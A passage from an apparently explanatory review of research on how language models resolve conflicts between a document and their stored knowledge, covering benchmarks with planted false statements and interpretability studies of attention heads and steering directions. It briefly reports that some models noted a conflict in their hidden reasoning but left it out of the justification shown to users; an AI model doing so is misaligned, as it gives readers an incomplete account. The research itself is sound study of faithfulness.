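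The test's design makes this outcome more likely. A model can pass only by repeating something false, so a method that pushes it toward true statements will push it away from the answer the test counts as correct. If the document were accurate, this conflict would disappear, and the same method might do little harm or even help. MQuAKE therefore measures how readily a model sets aside what it has learned, which is only part of what someone summarizing an accurate contract needs.

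Some of the counted failures are also debatable. In one example, the model replied that according to the context the language was German, but that the context was wrong and the answer was English. Bi and colleagues classed this reply as unfaithful, partly because it did not follow the required format. Many users would prefer it to a bare "German", since it reports the document accurately and points out the mistake.

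The methods might also have damaged the models' ability to reason in several steps or copy a format, which would lower MQuAKE scores even if the models trusted the context as much as before. Bi and colleagues partly address this by using MeLLo, a procedure that splits each question into single steps and checks each answer against the altered facts. Accuracy still fell, from 54.5 percent to between 22.6 and 39.4 percent for the smaller model. Running the same questions with true statements in the context would test this possibility more directly.

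The size of these losses probably doesn't carry over to current models. Llama 2 is several generations old, and most of the methods intervene while a model is generating text. Developers can also train a model for factual accuracy and faithfulness together, though training doesn't guarantee both. Bi and colleagues tried three training methods on the smaller model, one using its own judgments of which answers were true and two teaching it to refuse when it lacked knowledge. All three lowered MQuAKE accuracy, from 82.5 percent to between 50.2 and 59.3 percent.

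The FACTS scores suggest that newer models can avoid this trade-off. GPT-5 did far better than o3 on documents, with almost the same closed-book accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on its predecessor in both. Gemini 3 Pro's results would fit a trade-off, but slightly longer answers would explain them equally well. A developer who reports fewer knowledge errors should therefore test the same model before and after the change on both accurate and altered documents.

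## What models do when a text contradicts what they learned

Bi and colleagues put false statements in the context to measure the side effects of changing a model. The same technique can also test an unchanged model, because when the text contradicts what the model learned, the model's answer usually shows which one it used.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, summarized such tests with a memorization ratio. If $p_o$ is the share of altered texts on which a model gives the original answer, and $p_s$ the share on which it gives the substitute, the ratio is

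$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

If a model gives the original answer 30 times out of 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 20 times, its ratio is 30/80, or 37.5 percent.

A low ratio can mean that a model follows the text, but *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that it can also mean the model never knew the original answer, so testers need to ask the question closed-book first. Altering a text can also make it harder to read. According to *MemoReason* (2026), benchmarks that rewrite whole passages may change the sentence structure or move the evidence, so a lower score may have nothing to do with memory. *MemoReason* avoids this by filling the same templates with either real or invented details.

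### Two early results that seemed to disagree

Longpre and colleagues took questions with short factual answers and, in the passage accompanying each question, replaced every mention of the answer with a different one, usually of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917. Asked whom the US fought in World War I, a model that follows the passage answers Taiwan, while one that relies on its training answers Germany.

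One study trained T5, an older Google model, to answer questions from retrieved passages. When a passage contradicted the original answer, the version trained on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, still gave that answer up to 20 percent of the time. The version trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75 percent of the time. Larger models were more likely to keep the original answer.

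Much of this memory came from the question-and-answer training itself. The Natural Questions model had a ratio of 29.5 percent on questions from its training set, but only 1.5 percent on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. Models trained on less relevant passages also ignored the text more often. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a ratio below 3.6 percent on Natural Questions for a model trained with several passages per question.

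Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping single words made the altered texts too easy to reject. In one example, the altered text read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. So they had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting a different answer. In one, it wrote that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and that the government's website lists it as such.

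The same models that mostly kept their own answers after a word swap mostly gave them up when they read these passages. The table shows memorization ratios on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works that have Wikipedia pages. The models chose between the remembered answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain".

| Passages shown | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two against the remembered answer | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
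| One for, two against | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| Two for, two against | 63.3% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| Two for | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

A single supporting passage made a large difference. GPT-4 kept its answer about half the time even when two of the three passages opposed it. The order of the passages also mattered. With one passage on each side, Llama 2 7B's ratio was 33.3 percent when the supporting passage came first and 82.8 percent when it came second.

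The remembered answer was sometimes wrong. One model credited the film *The Cardinal* to the producer Martin Ransohoff, while the opposing passage correctly named Otto Preminger. The ratios therefore measure which source a model used, but not whether that source was correct.

### The three-regime study

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because they tested different situations, or "regimes". In the three regimes, a model sees only a conflicting document, sees the document alongside its own earlier answer, or receives instructions on which source to use.

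The study used 450 questions from PopQA, 150 each from rarely, moderately and often viewed Wikipedia pages. The "document" was a single sentence stating a wrong answer, which a program picked at random from answers of the same kind. For a film by Gus Trikonis, for example, the sentence named David Nutter as the director. Five models answered under the following conditions, in 9,970 calls total.

| Condition | What the model received | Calls |
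|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Only the question | 2,250 |
| Sentence alone | The false sentence, then the question | 2,250 |
| Reminder | A note saying what the model had answered closed-book, then the false sentence and the question | 2,250 |
| Conversation | The question and the model's closed-book answer as earlier turns, then a message that a new source disagrees, with the false sentence and the question | 2,220 |
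| Instruction | The false sentence and the question, with an order to use only the document or to use the model's own knowledge | 1,000 |

The next table gives each model's closed-book accuracy, followed by how often it gave the false answer. The instruction test used 100 of the questions.

| Model | Closed-book, correct | Sentence alone | Reminder | Conversation | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
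| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Instructions had the largest effect. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five gave the false answer essentially every time. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely gave it. Gemini had followed the document in almost all other conditions, so it evidently could set the text aside but did not by default.

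The last column leaves out answers that matched neither source. The paper's breakdown by popularity implies that these made up 34 of Claude's 100 answers and 49 of Gemini's. Across all 100 questions, Claude and GPT-5.5 each gave the false answer 5 times, Gemini 6, Llama 41 and DeepSeek 63.

The models had answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly without a document, so in many cases there was no correct memory to override. That does not explain why the strongest models gave the false answer so often. In the reminder condition, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer to 98.2 percent of the questions it had answered correctly without a document and 98.3 percent of those it had not. Llama, by contrast, gave the false answer to 56.6 percent of the questions it had got right and 83.0 percent of the others.

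The conversation condition is harder to interpret. Jeripity Venkata attributes the lower rates to the model having committed to an answer in an earlier turn, but the prompt also included a notice that a new source disagreed, which the reminder lacked. Either difference could have lowered the rates. The earlier answer was also in the context, so a model could repeat it without drawing on stored knowledge again. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies gave neither answer, so its low rate does not mean that it usually kept its own.

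### Well-known facts and implausible substitutes

In the conversation condition, most models were less likely to change their answer when the subject was popular. From the least-viewed to the most-viewed third of the questions, the rate of false answers fell from 95.3 to 71.7 percent for Claude, from 94.6 to 71.0 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 84.6 to 53.8 percent for Llama. Gemini's rate fell by only 1.5 points. In a regression, the odds of following the sentence were 31 to 40 percent lower for each 2.7-fold increase in page views. This is probably because popular facts appear more often in training data, so models store them more firmly.

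The substitutes may explain some of this. Llama was the only model that clearly resisted false sentences more when they concerned popular facts, even when it saw the sentence alone. Jeripity Venkata read 60 cases in which Llama had resisted, and some of the false sentences were absurd. One made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, the father of the US senator Rand Paul. Another named John Farrow, a film director who died decades before the series began, as the director of *Breaking Bad*.

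A model may reject such a sentence because it describes something impossible, rather than because the model generally favors memory over text. The more a model has learned about a subject, the more easily it can detect an absurd substitute, so these rejections could look like an effect of popularity. Removing all 60 of these questions roughly halved the strength of Llama's association between popularity and resistance in the conversation condition, from 0.34 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the association remained statistically significant. The test was strict because Llama had answered most of the 60 questions correctly closed-book, so removing them also removed real resistance.

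Jeripity Venkata attributes the older disagreement to word swaps leaving clues to the original answer, which fluent passages do not. This is plausible, but the study did not test it, because it used the same kind of sentence throughout. Xie and colleagues' comparison is better evidence because it used both kinds of text on the same models. Jeripity Venkata's high rates for a bare sentence do suggest that a text need not be long or detailed for models to follow it, as long as nothing in it points back to the original answer.

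### How much depends on the wording

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated and extended experiments that Yu, Merullo and Pavlick published in 2023. In the basic prompt, they told a model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for the capital of Poland. They tested 31 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters on 47,299 such prompts about 218 countries, and on questions about five other subjects.

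They also tried five wordings of the question, leaving the false statement unchanged. With the standard question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B never preferred the true capital. When the prompt instead ended with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model preferred the true capital 95 percent of the time. Qwen3-32B went from 2.1 to 95.2 percent. Wording had a small effect only in GPT-2, the oldest family, where results varied by 7 to 16 points.

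Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect. Averaged over the six subjects, it lowered the rate of remembered answers by 12.7 points in the Qwen3 family. In Mistral's Ministral-3 family, it raised the rate by 20.9 points for the ordinary assistant versions but lowered it by 5.0 points for the reasoning versions. Changes in individual subjects were sometimes larger. For questions about who wrote a book, post-training lowered the rate by 59.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and raised it by 61.6 points in the Ministral-3 assistant of the same size.

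The effect of popularity was less general than in the three-regime study. Seventeen of the 31 models clearly gave more remembered answers for frequently mentioned countries, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not. Those two may have been trained on so much text that they learned even obscure capitals well. Alternatively, the word counts that Fouilhé and colleagues used to estimate how often a country appears may not match the models' training data.

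In every model, replacing the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the rate of answers from the text, with a median increase of 19 points. This supports Xie and colleagues' finding that models are receptive to coherent passages. But irrelevant text could have a similar effect. Placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate at which one Pythia model chose the false capital from 29 to 93 percent, though it lowered the rate in many other models.

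These swings probably exaggerate what users of a chatbot would see. Fouilhé and colleagues gave all models raw text to continue, without the formatting that chat models expect, and limited written answers to ten tokens. The wordings are also not exact synonyms, since "Of course" may hint that the preceding statement needs correcting. The experiments still show that a single prompt is a poor basis for ranking models. They are also a reason to keep the question's wording fixed in the diagnostic check that changes a value in the passage, and then to repeat the whole comparison in other wordings.

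### Following a text and trusting it

The experiments do not support the idea that models have a stable tendency to accept what documents say, which developers and researchers sometimes imply when they describe a model as trusting its context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the document's answer 99 percent of the time in one condition and less than 10 percent in another, even though the document contained the same kind of false sentence in both. The difference shows how well the model follows instructions more than how it judges the document.

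A model can also repeat a word from the text without following the claim. Fouilhé and colleagues tested prompts saying that a certain city was *not* a country's capital. The smallest Pythia model preferred the named city 97 percent of the time, about as often as when the prompt said it *was* the capital. For Pythia-12B, the negation cut the rate from 51 to 9 percent. The small model appears to have copied the city name from the prompt, which a test with only positive statements would have counted as following the context.

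A model may also give few remembered answers because it never learned the facts. The smaller Pythia models and GPT-2 could not say who wrote any of the books, even without a false statement in the prompt. A claim that a model follows its context 95 percent of the time is informative only if it comes with the prompt, the kind of text and the model's closed-book accuracy on the same questions.

### FaithEval's three tasks

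*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tested models on about 4,900 questions with three kinds of difficult context. The prompt always told the model to answer using only the information provided.

- **Unanswerable:** GPT-4o rewrote a passage so that it no longer contained the answer. One passage gives figures for Dallas commuters in 2015, and the question asks about 2009. The correct reply is "unknown".
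- **Inconsistent:** two versions of a passage support different answers, such as two names for the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi*. The correct reply is "conflict".
- **Counterfactual:** a long invented text supports a wrong answer to a school science question. One explains that a branch floats because wood is magnetic, and the model gets credit for choosing that answer.

Ming and colleagues tested 18 models from 2024 or earlier. The table shows five of them, with ranks for the counterfactual task.

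| Model | Unanswerable | Inconsistent | Counterfactual, rank of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 94.4% | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 93.2% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9% | 56.3% | 15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.8% | 85.5% | 18 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6.3% | 2.6% | 1 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on the unanswerable and inconsistent tasks. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored highest on the counterfactual task but hardly ever detected that an answer was missing or that two passages disagreed. A model that gives whatever answer the text seems to offer would produce this pattern, which averaging the tasks into one faithfulness score would hide.

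GPT-4o answered 96.3 percent of the science questions correctly without a text. When given a false text, it gave the answer the text supported only 47.5 percent of the time. The first figure measures knowledge and the second measures compliance with the text, so the difference between them is not a decline in one ability. The texts were usable, since people checking a sample found the intended answer 95 percent of the time. Only 68.9 percent of the texts contained the exact answer phrase, but the gap remained when Ming and colleagues looked only at those texts.

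Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) reused some of this material in a newer paper, *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They gave false texts to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, using only questions that all five could reliably answer without a text. The models followed FaithEval's texts least often. On every other set, including one from Xie and colleagues and new texts on psychology, economics and health, they chose the false answer in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often.

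These results suggest that FaithEval's counterfactual task partly measures how readily models reject obviously false claims. Texts about magnetic wood are easy to recognize as wrong, so a low score on them is weak evidence that a model would ignore an ordinary document. The results don't update FaithEval's original scores, because Luo and colleagues used a different prompt and asked for a short justification with each answer.

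### When following the text is the wrong thing to do

FaithEval counts "wood is magnetic" as the right answer. Many people would object that a good assistant should not repeat this, and the objection holds if the user wants to know what is true rather than what the document claims. FaithEval's scoring is defensible because its instructions limit models to the context, but for the same reason a high score is weak evidence of how a model would answer a student who asks why branches float.

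Refusing to follow texts would be no better as a general policy. Suppose a document contradicts a model's memory and is right with probability $q$. Following the document gives a true answer with probability $q$, while keeping the remembered answer does so with probability at most $1-q$. Counterfactual benchmarks set $q$ to zero, but in ordinary use it may be high, since documents often contain newer information. Fouilhé and colleagues give an example from football. Argentina's men were world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, and a model trained before that match needs to accept a text that reports the result.

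Luo and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too much attention to which answer a model picks. A reply can give the document's answer and also warn that it conflicts with what the model learned, which lets the reader check. In their tests, only about a third of the answers contained such a warning. The most common failure was to adopt the false answer without mentioning the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict more often in their written reasoning than in the justification shown to the user, so they sometimes left out of the justification a conflict that appeared in their reasoning.

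They also tested realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet from a document with a false claim in it. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which readers are also least likely to catch. Models occasionally gave false warnings too, flagging a conflict in documents written to support the correct answer. Asking for warnings can also reduce accuracy. When Ming and colleagues gave models normal passages along with the instruction to report conflicts, average accuracy fell from 90 to 85 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85 to 83 percent for GPT-4o.

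### Tests with retrieved documents

Almost all of these experiments use texts that someone wrote or altered to create a conflict. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built the DRUID dataset to compare such texts with retrieved documents. They took 1,329 claims that fact-checking sites had assessed and collected up to five pieces of evidence for each, one from the fact-checkers' summary and the others from Google and Bing searches. Annotators marked whether each of the 5,490 pieces was relevant and whether it supported or refuted the claim.

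About half of the automatically retrieved texts took no clear position on the claim or lacked enough information to settle it. Synthetic tests exclude such texts because each text is written to support a definite answer. The retrieved texts were also longer and more tentatively worded than those in two widely used synthetic sets, CounterFact and Xie and colleagues' ConflictQA.

Conflicts with memory were less common in DRUID's retrieved texts than in CounterFact, which was designed to produce them. In CounterFact, 97.4 percent of the supporting texts contradicted what Llama 3.1 8B had answered without them. Hagström and colleagues conclude that synthetic datasets exaggerate both how strongly models use their context and how often a text pushes them toward the opposite answer. In DRUID, no single property of a text, such as its length or similarity to the claim, strongly predicted whether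 a model would use it, though properties related to the text's source were more closely associated with use.

FaithEval's unanswerable task may therefore resemble the everyday failures of a company's retrieval system more closely than the counterfactual task does. But DRUID covers claims that fact-checkers chose to investigate, and its rate of conflicts comes from small models. A system that answers questions about recently changed prices or regulations would probably encounter conflicts far more often, and the document would usually be right.

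## How a model produces an answer from the text or from memory

Tests with altered texts show which source an answer matches, but not how the model arrived at it. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can record the numbers the model computes as it produces an answer, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. Many of these experiments reuse the false statement that Poland's capital is London. The model can then copy London from the prompt or recall Warsaw from its training.

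### The two routes

Both routes end at the last position of the prompt, where the model chooses the next token. Each layer adds something to the residual stream there:

$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $m^{\ell}$ is what its feed-forward part adds.

Copying from the text is simpler than recalling from memory. An attention head gives the word "London" a high weight and adds numbers to the residual stream that make "London" more likely to come next. This requires no information about Poland. Many copying heads are induction heads, which find an earlier place where the current words appeared and copy the word that followed.

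Recall takes more steps and depends on attention heads as well as feed-forward layers. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages, based mainly on GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. First, early feed-forward layers add associated information at the position of the word "Poland". Attention heads then carry the question to the last position. In later layers, some heads bring over the stored capital from the position of "Poland", and others bring over "London" from the false statement.

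The usual summary, that attention heads copy information and feed-forward layers store it, is only roughly right, because some heads also seem to store facts. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head in GPT-2 that can turn the names of some countries into their capitals and is inactive on other kinds of task.

These contributions add up to a score, or logit, for each possible next token. In an invented example, London and Warsaw start with equal scores, copying adds 4 to London's, and recall adds 3 to Warsaw's. London is then ahead by 1, which makes it $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as likely as Warsaw. If another head subtracts 2 from London's score, Warsaw becomes about 2.7 times as likely as London, even though recall still adds only 3 to its score.

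### How researchers look inside a model

A model normally converts only its final residual stream into token scores. The logit lens applies the same conversion earlier, to see which token the model favors partway through:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^{\ell}) = \text{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\,W_U$$

LayerNorm rescales the numbers, and the matrix $W_U$ turns them into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can also convert the output of a single head, which shows whether that head adds more to the score for London or Warsaw. The method takes little compute, but it only observes the model and can be misleading in early layers.

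Ablation switches off part of a model, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with its average value. If Warsaw becomes less likely without a certain attention head, that head was contributing to the answer. Zeros may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, so the drop can also reflect general damage to the model.

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one respect and copy some of its internal numbers from one run into the other. Suppose one prompt has an instruction to ignore the context and the other has an instruction to use it. If copying the output of a few layers changes the answer from London to Warsaw, those layers carry information that affects which answer the model gives.

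Jin and colleagues tested their account with ablation. Switching off the feed-forward parts of early layers strongly affected the answer's probability, while switching off those of late layers had little or no effect. At the last position, the attention heads of the middle and late layers mattered most. When the model was about to give the remembered capital, preventing the last position from attending to the false capital made the remembered one more likely.

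Other prompts gave GPT-2 XL one correct and one false statement about the same country. The model gave the correct capital 97.6 percent of the time, but it appeared to copy it from the prompt instead of recalling it. A model can thus take an answer from the text even when it has the same answer in memory. This is another reason to change the value in a passage before deciding which source an answer came from.

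### Memory heads and context heads

If separate heads supply the two answers, adjusting those heads should change which answer the model gives. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested this on Pythia-1.4B, a small research model with 384 heads. They compared how much each head raised the score of the remembered capital and of the false one given in the text. They labeled a head a memory head if it favored the remembered capital and an in-context head if it favored the false one.

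Without intervention, the model gave the false capital in 26 percent of 62,992 prompts and the remembered one in 43 percent. When Yu and colleagues multiplied part of a single memory head's computation by −0.7, which reverses its effect, the figures became 86.2 and 4 percent. Strengthening the same head had a much smaller effect, raising remembered answers only to about 50 percent.

The head mainly promoted words related to geography. The same adjustment did not work on CounterFact, a set of statements about many subjects, where the model gave fewer remembered answers, fewer copied answers, and more answers that matched neither. The head probably helps to retrieve places and does not control the use of memory in general.

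Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found that some heads favor the remembered answer mainly by lowering the score of the competing word in the text. They used 10,000 prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favored the false word, here "Google", in 96 percent of them. Two of its 144 heads accounted for about 70 percent of the total contribution toward the remembered answer, "Apple". Both attended to "Google" and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of "Apple".

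When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to the false word by five, the remembered answer won in about 50 percent of cases, up from 4 percent. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, changing three heads raised the rate from 30 to about 50 percent. As in the invented example, the remembered answer can win because something suppresses the competing answer.

Such heads evidently suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is true. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, put true statements in the prompt, and the heads suppressed the copying of these too. Strengthening the heads could therefore make a model less faithful to a correct document. The heads' effects also varied with the subject, more so in the larger of the two models tested. With a large enough multiplier, the models increasingly gave answers that were neither the true word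 nor the false one.

Jin and colleagues could make models favor either memory or the text by removing several heads at once. Their method, PH3, finds the heads with a form of activation patching that follows one component's effect along a chosen path. They tested eight models, the largest of which was Llama 2 13B. On average, removing context heads raised the rate of remembered capitals from 49.7 to 93.7 percent, and removing memory heads raised the rate of capitals taken from the text from 50.3 to 88.8 percent. These effects are much larger than those Yu and colleagues achieved when they tried to promote memory, but they still come from short statements about capitals.

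### Heads that change roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether a head keeps its role when a single false sentence is replaced by a coherent paragraph that supports the same false answer. For a version of Google's small Gemma model, they ranked heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the text's answer after a single sentence. The table shows the top four, with the effect of removing them when the model read a paragraph.

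| Head removed | Change in probability of the text's answer, sentence | Change, paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four reversed. With the sentence, they worked against the text's answer, and with the paragraph they supported it. (The paper calls all four "context heads", although a head whose removal makes the text's answer more likely would normally count as a memory head.)

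This result shows that a head's role depends on the kind of text, but it doesn't show that roles flip at any small change of wording. Fouilhé and colleagues describe the heads as switching roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. But going from one bare sentence to a paragraph of supporting detail is more than a slight change, and in their tests the paragraph made every model follow the text more often.

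The same problem affected larger parts of the model. Li and colleagues removed attention blocks, feed-forward blocks and whole layers, one at a time, and looked for removals that made the remembered answer more likely whether the model was given no false text, a false sentence or a false paragraph. Across the 26 layers, removing any one of six attention blocks or one feed-forward block had this effect, but removing a whole layer never did.

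Removing many heads could also work less well than removing a few. With a false paragraph, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the one head whose removal helped most raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. This is probably because each removal changes what later heads receive, so a head that was copying may start to do something else.

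To avoid this, Li and colleagues developed JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice". It first runs the model unchanged and records the outputs of selected heads. In the second run, it adds or subtracts scaled copies of those outputs. Given false paragraphs on six subjects, Gemma gave the correct remembered answer an average of 0.2 percent of the time. JuICE raised this to 73.4 percent, and PH3 raised it to 42.4 percent. On Llama 2 7B, PH3 reached 54.5 percent from a similar starting point, so the earlier labels were still of some use beyond the short prompts used to produce them.

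Li and colleagues also show mathematically how one head could do both jobs. In their simplified model, a single head in the second layer can attend either to the answer in the text or to the subject of the question. The model gives the remembered answer if

$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the head attends to the text's answer and to the subject. $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it then promotes the copied and the remembered word. Attention turns scores into weights with an exponential, so a small difference in attention scores can outweigh a larger difference in the strength of the memory. Under further simplifications, ordinary training on copying and recall produces a head that does both, though real models have many heads and may divide copying and recall among them differently.

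### Entropy neurons

Some neurons also affect copying, along with attention heads. Neurons are the small units that make up a feed-forward layer, which has thousands of them. A small group called entropy neurons changes how evenly the model's probability is spread across tokens while barely changing the tokens' ranking.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, identified 12 such neurons in the last layer of Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. They replaced the neurons' values with averages and gave the model prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model switched to the text's answer in 2.5 percent of cases where its original answer had matched neither the text nor memory, and in 0.4 percent of cases where it had matched memory. When they did the same to random groups of 12 neurons, the figures were 0.3 and 0.2 percent.

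So these neurons seem to hold back copying, but they change very few answers. This may be because they hardly affect which token ranks first, so they can change the answer only when two tokens are nearly tied. The result was also less clear in some other models. In Phi-1.5 the neurons changed more answers than about 99 percent of random groups did, compared with 91 percent in Mistral 7B.

### A single direction for relying on the text

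Because heads change roles, it is hard to control a model head by head, but a model might still represent its choice of source in one place. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for such a representation. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of prompts with the same false text and question. In each pair, one prompt instructed the model to ignore the text and the other to use only the text.

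Activation patching showed that the instruction took effect in the attention heads of layers 12 to 16. Copying their output from one run into the other was enough to switch the answer. Yet the text's answer had a low probability until after layer 24, so the model seems to select its source before it retrieves the answer.

Minder and colleagues then searched the residual stream after layer 16 for one direction that carried this choice. A direction is a fixed pattern across the thousands of numbers in the stream, and the stream can contain more or less of it. If $h$ is the residual stream at the last position and $u$ is the direction, they replaced $h$ with

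$$\tilde h = (I - uu^{\top})\,h + c\,u$$

The first term removes the component of $h$ along the direction, and the second adds back a chosen amount. Setting $c$ to 6 made the model answer from the text, and setting $c$ to −6 made it answer from memory.

The researchers counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer for both settings. The trained model scored 95 percent with written instructions and 83 percent when they replaced the instructions by setting the direction. The ordinary assistant version of Llama, which was not trained on this task, scored 73 percent with the same direction, well above its score with written instructions. Similar directions worked in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

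The search selected this direction because it could change answers, which does not by itself show that models normally use it. But versions of Llama that separated the two instructions more clearly along this direction also did better on the task, with a correlation of 0.908, which is some evidence that the direction has a role in ordinary use. Such a role would also fit the three-regime study, where a written instruction largely stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6 from following false sentences, although Claude may work differently.

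A setting that controls whether the model uses the text or its memory would not explain errors such as copying a date from the wrong line of a document. Minder and colleagues also report that the method worked best when the text stated the answer outright. It worked less well when the text changed only one step of a calculation, for example by saying that 5 + 1 is 8 and leaving the model to work out (5 + 1)/2.

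### ReDeEP: errors when the document is right

The experiments so far mostly rely on false statements that researchers planted. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied errors that models made even when given accurate, relevant documents. They wanted to know whether such errors come from using the document too little, relying on stored knowledge too much, or both. Their main tests used Llama 2 7B Chat and the training set of RAGTruth, whose responses people had already labeled.

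They defined two scores. The External Context Score is meant to measure how much a head helps the model use the document. For each token $n$ of the response, and each head $h$ in layer $\ell$, it takes the 10 percent of document tokens that receive the most attention. If $I$ is that set and $x^L$ stands for the last layer's hidden states, the score is

$$E_n^{\ell,h} = \frac{e \cdot x_n^L}{\lVert e \rVert\,\lVert x_n^L \rVert}, \qquad e = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j \in I} x_j^L$$

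The cosine similarity between the average of the attended tokens and the token in the response is high when the model attends to a part of the document that resembles what it is writing.

The Parametric Knowledge Score is meant to measure how much stored knowledge a feed-forward layer adds:

$$P_n^{\ell} = \text{JSD}\big(q(x_n^{\text{mid},\ell}) \,\big\|\, q(x_n^{\ell})\big)$$

Here $q$ gives the next-token probabilities according to the logit lens, before and after the feed-forward part of layer $\ell$. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Both scores for a whole response are averages over its tokens.

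In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the context score was higher on average for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. The difference tended to be larger in heads that specialize in copying. Hallucinated responses had higher knowledge scores than truthful ones, especially in later layers.

The figure of 1,006 heads is weaker evidence than it seems, because every head's score compares its attended tokens with the same hidden state, $x_n^L$. If an unsupported word resembles the document less than a supported one does, almost every head will score lower, whatever that head is doing. The knowledge score has a similar weakness, because it counts any change that a feed-forward layer makes to the prediction, including changes unrelated to remembered facts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that both scores are proxies.

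They therefore also intervened in the model, replacing the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplying the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. As controls, they did the same to nearby heads and layers. They measured the model's loss on truthful responses, which rises when the model assigns those responses lower probability. The loss rose considerably more when they altered the selected heads and layers than when they altered the controls.

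This shows that the selected parts matter for producing truthful responses, but not that disturbing them leads to the kind of fabrication found in RAGTruth. Sun and colleagues measured the probability of existing responses and did not count errors in new ones. Multiplying a layer's output by ten is also so drastic that it could make any sensible text less likely.

### Attending to the right passage and losing it

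A low context score could mean that the heads attended to the wrong part of the document, or that they attended to the right part and the model then failed to use it. To find out which, Sun and colleagues took responses with hallucinations and split each document into passages. They found the passage that received the most attention while the model generated the false words, then asked GPT-4o whether that passage could show that those words conflicted with the document. The answer was yes in 77.5 percent of cases.

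They conclude that the model usually reads the right passage but loses the information while generating the response. Copy-suppressing heads, like those in GPT-2, are one possible cause. If they are right, many faithfulness errors happen after the model has found the evidence, so directing its attention to the correct passage would not be enough to prevent them.

This percentage calls for caution because Sun and colleagues do not report how often a randomly chosen passage would have passed the same test. In a short document, that could be fairly often. GPT-4o also received an explanation of the error, which may have made a connection easier to find. Finally, a model might attend to the relevant passage without processing the important detail correctly. For example, it might attend to a sentence that gives both the year a bridge opened and the year it was repaired, but not link each year to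 the right event.

### The ReDeEP detector and AARF

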